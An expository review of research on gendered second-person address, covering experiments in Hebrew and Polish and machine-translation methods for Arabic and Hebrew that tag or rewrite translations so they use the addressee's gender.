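Kricheli-Katz and Regev attribute their results mainly to stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them do worse at the task it concerns. On this account, the masculine verb makes gender more noticeable, which brings to mind the belief that men are better at maths. If so, the masculine should help women at a task associated with women.

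A follow-up experiment randomly assigned 680 people to a masculine or feminine version of a reading comprehension test about empathy. Women averaged 56.6 with the masculine version and 51 with the feminine (p = 0.042). The form of address made no significant difference to men. The women's result is hard to explain if the masculine only makes them feel left out, because that should lower their scores on any subject.

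A third experiment, with 674 people, used a task without a strong stereotype. Participants had one minute to write words beginning with successive letters of the alphabet. Women produced 45 letters in total when addressed in the feminine and 40.8 when addressed in the masculine (p = 0.058). Men also produced slightly more letters when addressed in the feminine, but the difference was not significant. The earlier draft also reports a reading test about playwrights and philosophy. Women averaged 49.4 with the feminine and 44.2 with the masculine, a difference that was also not significant at the usual level.

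Kricheli-Katz and Regev attribute women's lower scores on the neutral tasks to a general stereotype that men are more competent, and their higher scores on the empathy test to a specific stereotype in women's favour. This theory fits the results, but it is flexible enough that it could also explain different ones. Most of the p-values are also close to 0.05. A translator can't conclude that the masculine always makes women perform worse, and the empathy result suggests that it sometimes makes them perform better.

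### A change in Israel's college entrance exam

Israel's college entrance exam provides evidence from many more people, for whom the results have real consequences. Until December 2009, the Hebrew version addressed everyone in the masculine singular. The National Institute for Testing and Evaluation then switched to the masculine plural, so "answer" changed from ענה (*ane*) to ענו (*anu*). The plural is still masculine, but Hebrew speakers use it for men and women together, and the feminine plural is rare in everyday speech.

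In *Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities*, Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues (2023) studied 154,265 people who first took the exam between 2000 and 2012. Women's success rate on the maths questions rose from 59.5 to 63.2 per cent after the change, but men's also rose, from 68.7 to 70.7 per cent, so comparing results before and after would not have isolated the effect of the change.

The researchers therefore used sections that the institute had set both before and after the change, leaving out any questions that it had replaced. A maths section had 25 questions, and on average two of them used a gendered verb to address the reader. Let *D* be a group's success rate on these questions minus its success rate on questions without gendered address. The effect of the new wording on women, compared with men, is then

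(*D* for women after − *D* for women before) − (*D* for men after − *D* for men before)

The researchers compared each candidate's results on the two kinds of question, so a generally stronger or weaker group of candidates did not distort the answer. They also adjusted for each question's position and type.

Before the change, women did 1.5 percentage points worse on the gendered questions than on comparable ones. Afterwards, this gap disappeared. Men's results did not change, and neither women's nor men's results changed on the verbal questions, where Cohen and colleagues expected no effect because women do not face a similar stereotype there.

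Cohen and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is about a fifth of the gap between women and men in maths, but this applies only to the questions with gendered address. With two such questions in a section, the change produced about one extra correct answer for every 33 women. The true effect could be larger, because a masculine verb in one question might also affect how a woman does on the next, which this method would miss.

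The evidence from overall marks is inconclusive. *Gendered Language in Standardized Tests* (Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides on the same study, compares the marks of nearly 396,000 candidates before and after the change. After adjustment for background, women gained about 0.4 points on men in maths and 0.3 in the verbal part, on scales that run to 150, but lost 1.9 points in English. Something other than the wording evidently affected these gaps as well.

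The researchers also ran a placebo test 1,000 times, picking two maths questions at random and analysing them as if they were the gendered ones. Between 5 and 10 per cent of these runs produced an effect above 1.5 points (the slides put the 95th percentile at 1.8), so the result is only suggestive. The maths sample included 45,082 people but only about 18 gendered questions across nine sections, so a few unusual questions could affect the result considerably.

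A further check used verbs and phrases that Hebrew spells the same in the masculine and feminine singular, such as "you must". A woman could already read these as feminine, so switching to the plural should have made no difference. The estimated effect was 0.5 points and not statistically significant, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on the gendered questions.

### The plural and the slash

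The exam never used the feminine, so we can't tell from it whether women would have done even better with that form. Kricheli-Katz and Regev's *Does the Hebrew Language Fail Women?* (2021) compares more forms across five experiments with Hebrew-speaking adults, the last of which tested the masculine plural and slash forms. Women did best across all five experiments with the masculine plural, which did not lower men's scores.

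The masculine plural may have done better than the slash form, even though the slash form names women explicitly, because a slash draws attention to gender every time it appears, while a plural that people use for mixed groups lets the reader forget about it. That difference would matter if stereotype threat is what lowers women's scores. Israel's Ministry of Education had already told teachers in 2002 to use either form, and on this evidence the plural is the better choice.

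The plural is also a practical choice for translation into Hebrew. A translator who has to render "Answer the following questions" for unknown readers can write *anu* without guessing their gender. The plural suits exam instructions, forms and app messages better than a letter to one person. The experiment did not test other languages, and in Polish, for instance, the familiar masculine plural would suggest to a lone reader that the message was meant for several people.

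### How long it takes to read the verb

Many things besides a verb ending can affect a test score. Szuba and colleagues measured a more immediate response, the time people take to read a single Polish verb. Their results cover 82 native speakers, 50 women and 32 men, aged 18 to 31 and mostly students.

The participants read short stories on a screen and pressed a button to see each new word. In one story, the reader has to imagine moving to Norway and then reads, "Once you checked the transport to the airport". The verb was either the masculine *sprawdziłeś* or the feminine *sprawdziłaś*. A control version used a verbal noun that does not show the reader's gender, *po sprawdzeniu*, "after checking". The researchers tested the stories beforehand to make sure they did not suggest a man or a woman.

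Everyone read the masculine stories in the first half and the feminine ones in the second, with control stories in both. The researchers chose this order because women who had already seen the feminine might no longer take the masculine as a form for everybody. The average reading times, in milliseconds, were:

| Readers and form | Gendered verb | Verbal noun | Word after gendered verb | Word after verbal noun |
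|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, masculine | 650 | 661 | 661 | 666 |
| Men, masculine | 573 | 606 | 603 | 626 |
| Women, feminine | 491 | 515 | 527 | 488 |
| Men, feminine | 545 | 522 | 556 | 528 |

Szuba and colleagues found that people read verbs of their own gender faster than the verbal noun. Men read masculine verbs 33 milliseconds faster than the nouns, and women read feminine verbs 24 milliseconds faster. The researchers had expected people to read verbs of the wrong gender more slowly than the nouns, but women took 650 milliseconds over masculine verbs and 661 over the nouns. Men took 23 milliseconds longer over feminine verbs than over the nouns, which the researchers regard as very little difference. The test for the overall pattern gave a p-value of 0.02.

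Women read the masculine verbs 11 milliseconds faster than the verbal nouns, which counts against the claim that the masculine slows them down. But the nouns differ from the verbs in more than gender, so the experiment can't show whether masculine verbs slow women down or just don't speed them up. Women and men can still be compared, because they read the same verbs and nouns. Men read the masculine verbs 33 milliseconds faster than the nouns, so women were at a relative disadvantage of about 22 milliseconds per verb.

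Reading times on the next word complicate even this result. Both women and men read that word more slowly after a feminine verb than in the control, women by 39 milliseconds and men by 28. Over the two words together, women were 16 milliseconds faster than the control with the masculine and 15 slower with the feminine. Men were 56 milliseconds faster with the masculine (33 on the verb and 23 on the next word) and 51 slower with the feminine (23 and 28). So women did no worse with the masculine than with the feminine, though men benefited from the masculine much more than women did.

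Szuba and colleagues offer two explanations and call both speculative. Feminine verbs may take more effort because people see them less often. Or readers may first check the verb against their own gender and only then consider the wider context, in which the masculine is acceptable for anyone but the feminine is not. The fixed order of the stories also adds doubt, since everyone read faster in the second half and women sped up more than men. They suggest repeating the experiment with each participant reading only one gender.

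### Is the masculine neutral by convention?

Many people would object that the masculine generic is an established convention and that women know it includes them. Yeaton, Muelas-Gil and Scontras report in *Gender-inclusive language as a Rational Speech Act in Spanish* that the Spanish Royal Academy holds that a masculine plural such as *bomberos* ("firefighters") includes women and men equally. Cohen and colleagues report that the French government took a similar position in 2022, when it reversed its rules on gender-neutral language in official documents.

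A form can include everybody in its meaning and still affect people differently. The objection is right that the masculine can include women, and those who sat the Israeli exam before 2009 knew that the instructions were for them. But the women in the exam and the maths experiment appear to have done slightly worse with the masculine singular, even though they had grown up with it. In Polish, only the masculine is an accepted form for everyone, but this convention gave women no visible help with the verb itself. They gained as little from the masculine as men did from the feminine.

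Some of the evidence favours the convention. The best form for Hebrew-speaking women was the masculine plural, which is a masculine generic, and Polish readers of both sexes read on more easily after a masculine verb than after a feminine one. The Spanish example, *bomberos*, is also a plural. The case for the convention looks reasonable for a plural "you" and considerably weaker for the singular.

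Even plurals are not always neutral when they describe people instead of addressing them. Szuba and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gygax and colleagues (2008) in which people read a sentence about a group, such as social workers, and judged whether a second sentence made sense after it. Participants took longer to accept a sentence about "some of the women" than one about the men in German and French, where the noun was a masculine plural, but not in English, where the noun has no gender. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* reviews many studies with similar results. Szuba and colleagues also cite two studies, one of them on Dutch, that found no such bias.

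Research on questionnaires comes closer to the problem of "you". *The dark side of gendered language* (Vainapel, Shamir and colleagues, 2015) compared a questionnaire on academic motivation written in the masculine generic with a gender-neutral version. Women who filled in the masculine version reported valuing their studies less than women who filled in the neutral one. A company that translates a customer survey with a masculine default could therefore change women's answers as well as annoy them.

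None of the three studies tested a masculine default where the convention does not apply, as in a letter that begins "Dear Anna". The effect could be stronger there because the form is plainly a mistake, or weaker because a reader who recognises a machine translation may dismiss it as a software error.

All three studies divided their readers into women and men, so they can't show how non-binary readers react. The wrong form may also mean something different to trans readers. A trans woman who keeps getting messages in the masculine may well see them as a denial of her gender, even if grammar books treat the masculine as generic. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) cites research that links continual misgendering to depression and suicidality, though the paper itself is about how language models refer to people in meeting summaries,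 not how they address them.

### The cost of correcting a translation

Research on gender bias in machine translation has seldom involved the people who use the translations. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that relied on people to measure bias. In 18 of those, people, often expert linguists, evaluated the system's output.

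Savoldi and colleagues then measured how much work the bias causes. They had 88 people correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. The sentences came in sets of 250. One person made each translation feminine and another made it masculine, so any difference in effort came from the gender, not the difficulty of the sentence.

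Correcting a set of 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. People changed 221 of the sentences for the feminine and 64 for the masculine. According to the study's summary, the feminine needed four times as many edits, but based on the averages in its results, the edit rate was a little over three times as high.

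The gap depended on whether the English indicated the gender. For Italian sentences with a clue such as "she" in the English, the feminine took 36 per cent longer. For short Italian sentences without a clue, it took 178 per cent longer, because Google Translate had usually chosen the masculine already. Every sentence in the study contained at least one word that needed a gender, so the average gap in ordinary text would be smaller.

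The researchers also worked out what the corrections would cost for 5,629 words of Italian. If the translator charges by the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. If the translator charges by the word, both cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work on the feminine version without pay. The €25 difference arises because the price goes up once the edit rate passes 10, and the feminine version scored 10.92. If the feminine version had needed slightly less editing, the two would have cost the same, even though the feminine would still have taken more work.

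BLEU scores reflected little of this effort. The difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the difference in editing. A developer who relies on BLEU to track gender bias could miss most of the work that the bias creates for users.

These sentences came from Wikipedia biographies, which describe other people, and from TED talks, where the gendered words referred to the speaker. None was chosen to test how a translation addresses its reader. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) cites the study as evidence that misgendered users have to spend resources on corrections, but that paper also deals with speakers.

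A wrongly gendered "you" probably affects people differently depending on whether they can correct it. A woman who translates her own biography into Spanish can change *amigo* to *amiga* before anyone else sees it, but a woman who receives a letter translated in the masculine can't correct it, and the sender may not know the language well enough to notice the mistake. If the same message goes to a thousand customers, correcting one copy is not enough. The sender needs both feminine and masculine versions and has to know which customer should get which, or else pay for a wording that suits them all.

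## English to Arabic: labelling the listener's gender and rewriting the output

In Arabic, many more sentences depend on the gender of the person addressed than on the gender of the speaker. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues at Microsoft counted both in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*. They drew 1,000 random sentences from a collection of film and television subtitles and checked by hand whose gender affected the Arabic:

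| Whose gender affects the Arabic | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 48.5% |
| The addressee's only | 46.9% |
| The speaker's only | 3.1% |
| Both | 1.5% |

*The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* provides a second count, covering 58,035 subtitles with a form of "I" or "you" in the English. The written Arabic showed only the addressee's gender in 30 per cent of them, only the speaker's in 5.3 per cent, and both in 1.1 per cent. A sample chosen for those pronouns ought to contain more gendered sentences than a random one, so the earlier figure of 46.9 per cent may be too high. Spelling could explain part of the difference, because the corpus leaves out pairs such as *laʿibta* and *laʿibti* ("you played"), which look the same without vowels. In both counts, the addressee's gender matters several times as often as the speaker's.

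The main reason is that Arabic verbs mark the gender of "you" but not of "I". "I play" is *alʿabu* whoever says it, but "you play" is *talʿabu* to a man and *talʿabīna* to a woman. Commands change in the same way. A speaker's own gender shows mostly in adjectives and nouns, as in "I am certain", and people describe themselves less often than they use a verb with "you". Among the subtitles with either pronoun, 42.5 per cent had only first-person forms in the English and 36.4 per cent only second-person ones, so the reason is not simply that "you" comes up more often.

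### Tags, first used for German politeness

In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) used tags to control whether a system translated "you" into German as the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*. Of 5.58 million pairs of English and German subtitles, a program labelled 1.09 million familiar and 0.48 million polite, based on the pronouns and commands in the German. The researchers then added the label as a tag at the end of the English sentence.

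The training data might pair "Are you kidding?" and a polite tag with *Machen Sie Witze?*, and the same question and a familiar tag with *Machst du Witze?* The tag predicts the German pronoun better than anything in the English sentence does, so the network learns to rely on it. The network's design doesn't have to change, because the tag is just another input word, and the attention mechanism can already weight each input word differently for each output word.

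A user might leave the tag out, or might set it to "polite" for a whole film, including lines that address nobody. Sennrich and colleagues trained the network to handle both cases. They left the tag off a random half of the labelled sentences, so that it also learned to translate without one. They put a random tag on half of the neutral sentences, so that it learned to ignore irrelevant tags. In 2,000 random subtitles, the system produced 1,385 neutral translations without a tag and 1,386 with the polite tag.

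On 2,000 sentences containing "you", the polite tag produced 1,728 polite translations and 64 familiar ones, an agreement score of 96.4 per cent. The familiar tag scored 98.5 per cent. Some failures were understandable, such as "You foolish boy", which came out familiar even with the polite tag because people rarely say it politely.

BLEU rose from 20.7 without tags to 23.9 when each tag matched the human translation, but fell to 17.9 when every sentence had the polite tag. A tag therefore helps only if it is correct. Sennrich and colleagues suggested that tags could also mark the gender of the people in a conversation, provided that somebody could label the training data reliably.

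### Finding the addressee's gender in Arabic text

Elaraby and colleagues had trouble finding such data. A collection of Egyptian telephone calls was labelled with the speakers' genders, but it was small and in dialect. TED talks have known speakers but no particular listener. Subtitles had the right kind of conversation but no record of who was speaking to whom, so the researchers inferred the genders from the Arabic word forms. They kept the 4 million of 6 million subtitle pairs in which the English and Arabic lines matched well.

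A program first identified each Arabic word's part of speech and grammatical features. A set of rules then looked for evidence of gender:

- A feminine second-person verb means that the addressee is a woman.
- A command has the addressee's gender.
- An adjective after "you" has the addressee's gender, whether or not a verb such as "were" or "became" comes between them.
- A noun or adjective after *yā* ("O"), which Arabic speakers use to call out to someone, also shows the gender, as in *yā rajul*, "O man".
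- An adjective after "I" has the speaker's gender.

The researchers tested the rules on 1,000 random sentences. Precision is the share of the program's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of sentences that should have received a label and did.

| Label | Precision, Arabic only | Recall, Arabic only | Precision, with English | Recall, with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male addressee | 63.2% | 11.7% | 92.3% | 70.3% |
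| Female addressee | 93.3% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 71.4% |
| Male speaker | 80.0% | 19.0% | 91.7% | 52.4% |
| Female speaker | 100% | 25.0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The first version did badly because many Arabic verb forms are ambiguous. Without vowels, أصبحت can mean "I became", "you became" or "she became". The second version looked for "I" or "you" in the matching English phrase, which usually resolved the ambiguity. This helped most with male addressees, perhaps because *talʿabīna* is only used to address a woman, while *talʿabu* can mean either "you play", said to a man, or "she plays".

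The speaker figures probably rest on very few sentences. For example, the rules would get exactly the table's precision and recall for male speakers if 11 of their 12 male labels were correct and they found 11 of the 21 sentences with male speakers. The labels were still good enough to train on. The rules produced about 900,000 labelled sentences from the 4 million subtitles, many with a label for only the speaker or only the listener.

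### Training the Arabic system

The system used four tags, for a male or female speaker and a male or female addressee. Elaraby and colleagues first trained it on nearly all 4 million sentences, including tags where available, and then continued training on only the 900,000 labelled ones.

The results of this second stage depended on the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each training step. Two more passes through the labelled data at the original rate raised BLEU by 2 points on sentences where gender mattered but lowered it by 0.38 points overall. Ten passes at a tenth of the rate gave better results on both measures, so the researchers used that version.

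They also needed a way to decide when gender mattered. The second stage of training included only gendered sentences, but in use every sentence would have a tag, even "It is raining". Sennrich and colleagues had trained their network to ignore irrelevant tags. The Arabic system instead applied a separate set of rules to the English before translation. It sent a sentence to the further-trained model if the rules found a pattern such as "I am" with an adjective, "you" with a verb, or a verb at the beginning, which usually signals a command. Other sentences went to the original model. The rules had a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, so they missed one in five of the sentences that needed the gender.

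The final test used 1,300 sentences, of which the rules selected 300. BLEU rose from 20.04 to 22.18 on those 300 and from 20.49 to 21.07 on the full set.

A gain of 2 BLEU points from a single fact about each person is substantial, but BLEU doesn't measure how many women the system addressed correctly, and the researchers did not report results for men and women separately. The average probably hides a larger gain for women, since a system with a masculine default already addresses most men correctly. The test also assumed that the tags were correct. In later work on Polish, Vincent and colleagues compared tagging with other ways of supplying such facts.

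### Gender from a voice

The Arabic system was meant for spoken conversation, and Elaraby and colleagues expected to get the tags from people's voices. A voice may suggest the speaker's gender but not the listener's. By their count, knowing only the speaker's gender would be enough to determine the Arabic wording in 3.1 per cent of sentences and would leave the listener's gender unresolved in 48.4 per cent.

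In a conversation between two people, the system can use the gender it inferred from one person's voice to translate what the other says next. This fails for the opening sentence, because the listener hasn't spoken yet. In a larger group, the system would also have to work out whom the speaker is addressing. The people hearing an announcement may never speak, which would leave the system without a voice to infer gender from.

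Even the speaker's gender is harder to infer from voice than the best results suggest. Elaraby and colleagues cite research in which pitch alone separated men from women perfectly on a set of clean recordings. Pitch works less well with background noise, on the telephone, and across different languages. Women's and children's voices also overlap, and a classifier that had to choose between a man, a woman and a child was right only 85 per cent of the time. Methods that combine more features of the voice do better, with 97.8 per cent accuracy on one noisy set of recordings.

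These accuracies also depend on what the test counts as correct. A classifier compares a voice with recordings labelled male or female, but a translation should use the forms the person wants. A trans woman whose voice resembles the recordings of men, or any woman with a low voice, could be addressed in the masculine in every sentence. The classifier also has no category for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

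The people in the conversation may also find the mistake hard to correct. The English speaker doesn't understand the Arabic and won't notice it, while the Arabic speaker may think the other person chose the wrong form deliberately. Asking each person's gender once, before the conversation starts, would be more reliable and take a few seconds.

### Four versions of each Arabic sentence

A second approach rewrites the translation system's output without changing the system itself. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, by Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, provides sentences that differ only in gender, for training and testing programs that do this rewriting. To build it, professional linguists labelled subtitles and rewrote the gendered ones for the other combinations of male or female speaker and male or female addressee.

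The linguists could change a word's form or replace it with another word, but could not add or remove words. A program could therefore align the versions and identify which words changed with the speaker's gender and which with the listener's. In "Baby, I'm so scared right now", the word for "scared" is *khāʾif* or *khāʾifa*, depending on the speaker's gender, and the word for "baby" is *ʿazīzī* or *ʿazīzatī*, depending on the listener's.

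Of the original sentences that marked only the addressee's gender, 70 per cent addressed men. The researchers balanced the corpus by adding the rewritten sentences as inputs, which brought it to 80,326 sentences. The linguists were also told not to assume that couples are heterosexual, so "you are my husband" does not indicate the speaker's gender.

About 3 per cent of the gendered words had to be replaced entirely, not just given a different ending. For example, one version of "I'm right here, Dad" replaces *abī* ("my dad") with *ummī* ("my mum"). This is reasonable as a rewrite of the Arabic, but it would mistranslate the English.

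The corpus also gives a cleaner measure of the masculine default than an ordinary test set, because the four references for each sentence differ only in gender. In September 2021, the researchers compared Google Translate's output with each reference. On sentences that marked only the addressee's gender, the output scored 13.1 BLEU against the masculine references and 8.6 against the feminine. When the English contained a feminine noun such as "mother", the output still scored 0.7 to 0.8 points higher against the references addressed to men, though the noun did not always refer to the addressee.

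### Rewriting the translation

Suppose a translator renders "I am glad to know you" as *anā saʿīda bi-maʿrifatikum*. The Arabic forms indicate a woman speaking to several men or to a mixed group, but the user is a man speaking to several women. The system in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* would correct the sentence in three steps.

First, the system labels the gender of each word and whose gender it is, using a language model trained on Arabic text and then on the corpus. Here *saʿīda* ("glad") is feminine for the speaker, and the ending *-kum* ("you") is masculine for the people addressed. The system labels the main part of a word separately from an attached pronoun because they can refer to different people.

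Next, it rewrites the words that don't match the user's request. *Saʿīda* becomes *saʿīd*, and *-kum* becomes *-kunna*. The system looks up each word in a table of pairs from the corpus, taking the previous word into account where it can. If the word isn't there, it uses a morphological generator, which builds Arabic word forms from a dictionary and rules. If that fails, a small neural network spells a new form letter by letter, guided by a tag for the desired gender.

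These tools can offer several forms for one word, so the last step chooses between the resulting sentences. A language model hides each word in turn and calculates how likely it is, given the rest. The score of a sentence *W* with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on is

score(*W*) = Σ log P(*wᵢ* | all the other words in *W*)

and the system outputs the sentence with the highest score.

Alhafni and colleagues compared this system with single networks that rewrote whole sentences. Precision here is the share of the changes that were right, *P*, and recall is the share of the necessary changes that the system made, *R*. They combined the two as

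F0.5 = 1.25 · *P* · *R* / (0.25 · *P* + *R*)

which gives precision more weight than recall. The results on the development set, the part of the corpus reserved for comparing designs, were:

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 89.36 |
| Single network, gender supplied without a tag | 64.76 | 67.40 | 65.27 | 93.31 |
| Single network, gender supplied as a tag | 78.97 | 79.84 | 79.14 | 96.17 |
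| Three steps, word table only | 88.22 | 71.22 | 84.20 | 96.54 |
| Three steps, all three tools | 88.46 | 86.74 | 88.11 | 98.04 |

Supplying the gender as a tag raised the single network's F0.5 by nearly 14 points. The word table was already precise, and the other two tools helped mainly with words missing from it. Most words suit either gender, so leaving every sentence unchanged scored 89.36 BLEU, and BLEU again understates the differences. The system reached an F0.5 of 88.42 on the final test set, with some extra training data that it had generated itself.

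Across the four versions of the 6,647 development sentences, the system made errors in 928 sentences addressed to women and 547 addressed to men. About two thirds of all the errors came from the first step, finding the gendered words.

Alhafni and colleagues then applied the system to Google Translate's output and compared the BLEU scores before and after:

| Speaker and addressee | Google Translate | After rewriting |
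|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
| Man to woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

Rewriting reduced the gap between the first row and the last from 2.63 points to 0.48. The scores stayed low because rewriting changes only gender, so other mistranslations remain.

*The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) turned the method into a web tool. A user enters English or Arabic, chooses a gender for "I", "you" or both, and gets the rewritten versions with the gendered words highlighted. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022) gave other research teams the same problem of producing all four versions of a sentence.

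The only choices are masculine and feminine. Alhafni and colleagues knew of no published sociolinguistic research on alternatives in Arabic, although they mention grassroots work on queer language elsewhere. They also warn that someone could deliberately use the system to rewrite a text in a gender its reader doesn't want.

### What each method needs, and when

A tagging system needs the addressee's gender before it translates, but a rewriting system can use it afterwards. With rewriting, a company could translate a letter once, store it, and produce the masculine or feminine version whenever a customer states or changes a preference.

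The methods also need different access to the translator. To add tags, a developer has to train the translator, and the Arabic system needed 900,000 labelled sentence pairs. A rewriter can work on the output of a translator that the developer can't retrain, such as Google's. Fairslator does a similar job using rules.

But the rewriter's only input is the Arabic, so it can't use the English to tell whether أصبحت was "I became", "you became" or "she became". Checking the English greatly improved the labelling rules for the tagging system, and it might also prevent some of the rewriter's errors in finding gendered words. A tagging system has both the English sentence and the gender, so it can use a different construction if that suits the addressee better, whereas the rewriter has to keep the sentence word for word.

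With either method, an Arabic speech synthesiser also needs the addressee's gender to choose between *laʿibta* and *laʿibti*.

### Arabic in language models, 2025–2026

The masculine default persists in newer systems. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, had four language models translate English into Egyptian Arabic and checked 100 sentences by hand. When the English left the gender open, three of the models defaulted to the masculine, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Jais 2, which specialises in Arabic. The fourth, a 2024 version of Cohere's Command R, often chose the feminine. Jon and colleagues suggest that this is an implicit way of reducing bias, but they give no counts, and a feminine guess is still wrong when the listener is a man.

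Two other comparisons found large differences between models, though neither isolates "you". In *Gender Issues between Gemini and ChatGPT* (Algobaei, Alzain and colleagues, 2025), two professional annotators assessed English–Arabic translations, and Gemini handled gender more accurately than ChatGPT. *HALF* (2025) reports bias scores for Arabic (lower is better) ranging from 0.194 for Claude 4 to 0.573 for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its test covers people mentioned in a sentence, not the person addressed.

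Much more data on the addressee's gender is now available. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) contains about 107,000 turns of conversation in the dialects of 13 Arab countries, each labelled with the gender of the speaker and the addressee. Native speakers translated the turns from English, and a second person from the same country checked each translation. Translators sometimes overlooked the gender label. For "Please look up at the half-moon windows above the doorway", a Yemeni translator wrote the plural, and the reviewer changed it to the feminine singular.

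El Mekki and colleagues then told language models the speaker's and the addressee's genders in the instructions, using ordinary words instead of a tag. Native speakers judged that 86.3 to 100 per cent of the translations used the right forms, depending on the model and country. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning set to medium, the figure was at least 95.2 per cent in every country. The judges assessed the speaker's and the addressee's forms together. They did not assess translations made without the genders, so these results don't show how much the instructions helped.

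The instruction had little effect on the automatic scores, which used spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. For Cohere's Command A model, adding the genders changed the score by less than 0.8 points in eight of nine countries and lowered it by 3.6 in Tunisia. One reason may be that the Arabic turns average 13 words, compared with about seven in the subtitle corpus, so one wrong ending affects a smaller part of the text.

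*AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which research teams translated the same kind of conversations, with the genders supplied. The organisers ranked the translations by spBLEU, with chrF++ as a secondary score. They did not score gender separately, so a team had little to gain from getting it right. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner of the track without a size limit, which also used spBLEU to choose its output. For each turn, it compared translations from 11 systems and picked, from four of them, the one that overlapped most with the rest.

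Alkhder, Pasa and colleagues (2026) entered a small model they had trained for the task, using prompts that stated the gender of the speaker and the addressee (*alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026*). They found agreement errors in eight of the 60 translated turns they checked, but do not report how many concerned the addressee.

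## English to Hebrew: adding "she told him" before the sentence

*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) describes a method in which the user types a short phrase such as "She told him:" before the English sentence, sends both to an ordinary translation service, and deletes the translated phrase from the result. This requires neither retraining the translator nor a separate rewriting program. The researchers tested the method mainly on Google's English-to-Hebrew system.

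The speaker's gender matters more often in Hebrew than in Arabic. Hebrew present-tense verbs developed from participles and agree in gender with "I" as well as with "you", so "I love" is *ani ohev* if a man says it and *ani ohevet* if a woman does. Google's system had to choose a gender when translating from English, and in March 2019 it translated "I work as a doctor" with the masculine verb *oved* and "I work as a nurse" with the feminine *ovedet*.

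### How the prefix works

The English sentence "I love you" doesn't show the gender of the speaker or the listener. If a woman is saying it to a man, the user can enter "She told him: I love you", and the system should return *hi amra lo: ani ohevet otkha*. To do this, the system must link "I" to "she", which makes the verb feminine, and "you" to "him", which makes the pronoun masculine. The user then deletes *hi amra lo:* and keeps *ani ohevet otkha*. With "He told her:", the result should be *ani ohev otakh*.

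The second link makes no difference to this sentence in writing, because *otkha* (to a man) and *otakh* (to a woman) are both spelled אותך. "Do you love me?" shows the link better, because the pronoun and the verb are both spelled differently for a man and a woman. After "She told him:" the translation should be *ata ohev oti?*, and after "She told her:" it should be *at ohevet oti?*

Nobody had trained Google's system to use such prefixes. Moryossef and colleagues conjectured that its training data included enough sentences in which "I" and "she" refer to the same person, such as "I'm tired, she said", for it to learn the connection. Earlier research had found that translation systems can learn to infer what a pronoun refers to, given enough context.

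The colon also makes the translated prefix easy for a simple program to find and remove, since the Hebrew output kept the same structure in 99.8 per cent of the researchers' examples. The words before the colon are grammatically separate, so what remains is still a complete sentence. The researchers also mention "She told them that" as a possible prefix, but this is riskier because in a sentence like "She told him that I love you", "I" no longer refers to the woman.

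### One monologue, eleven translations

The main test used a stand-up comedy show, *Sarah Silverman: A Speck of Dust*. It has 1,244 English sentences, all spoken by a woman to a theatre audience, and the researchers used its Hebrew subtitles as the reference translation. They sent the sentences to Google's system one at a time, first with no prefix and then with each of ten prefixes, from "He said:" to "She said to them:". With no prefix, most translations seemed to have a male speaker and a single listener.

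The BLEU scores were:

| Speaker in the prefix | No listener | "to him" | "to her" | "to them" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 18.67 | | | |
| "He said" | 19.20 | 19.25 | 19.30 | 19.50 |
| "I said" | 19.84 | not tested | not tested | 20.23 |
| "She said" | 20.80 | 20.82 | 20.98 | 20.97 |

Moryossef and colleagues emphasise that the correct prefix, "She said to them:", improved the score by 2.3 points. But "He said:" also improved it by about half a point, even though it gives the wrong gender. They suggest that "said" leads the system to produce more conversational Hebrew, which is closer to the subtitles of a comedy show.

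The "I said" row supports this explanation. In Hebrew, "I said" is *amarti* whether a man or a woman is speaking, so the prefix contains no information about gender. It still raised BLEU by 1.17 points, more than half of the 2.13-point gain from "She said:". Comparing "She said:" with "He said:" gives a fairer estimate of the effect of the speaker's gender, 1.6 points, because the two prefixes differ only in the pronoun.

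A second test used speeches from the European Parliament, which Google translated from English to French. Adding the prefix raised BLEU from 39.33 to 39.95 for male speakers and from 39.02 to 39.95 for female speakers. The larger gain for women is consistent with a masculine default in the system, but as in the first test, some of both gains could come from the word "said".

### Why BLEU is a poor measure of gender

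BLEU can rise when gender translation hasn't improved, as it did with "I said:", and it can stay the same when gender translation has improved a great deal. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) showed the latter with TED talks in *Gender in Danger?*. They compared two versions of a system that turned speech into text and then translated the text, one with a tag for the speaker's gender and one without. Every test sentence had at least one word that needed a gender in French or Italian. Accuracy here is the share of those words that the system translated correctly and in the right gender.

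| | Without tag | With tag |
|---|---|---|
| French, BLEU | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| French, accuracy on feminine words | 39.6% | 53.8% |
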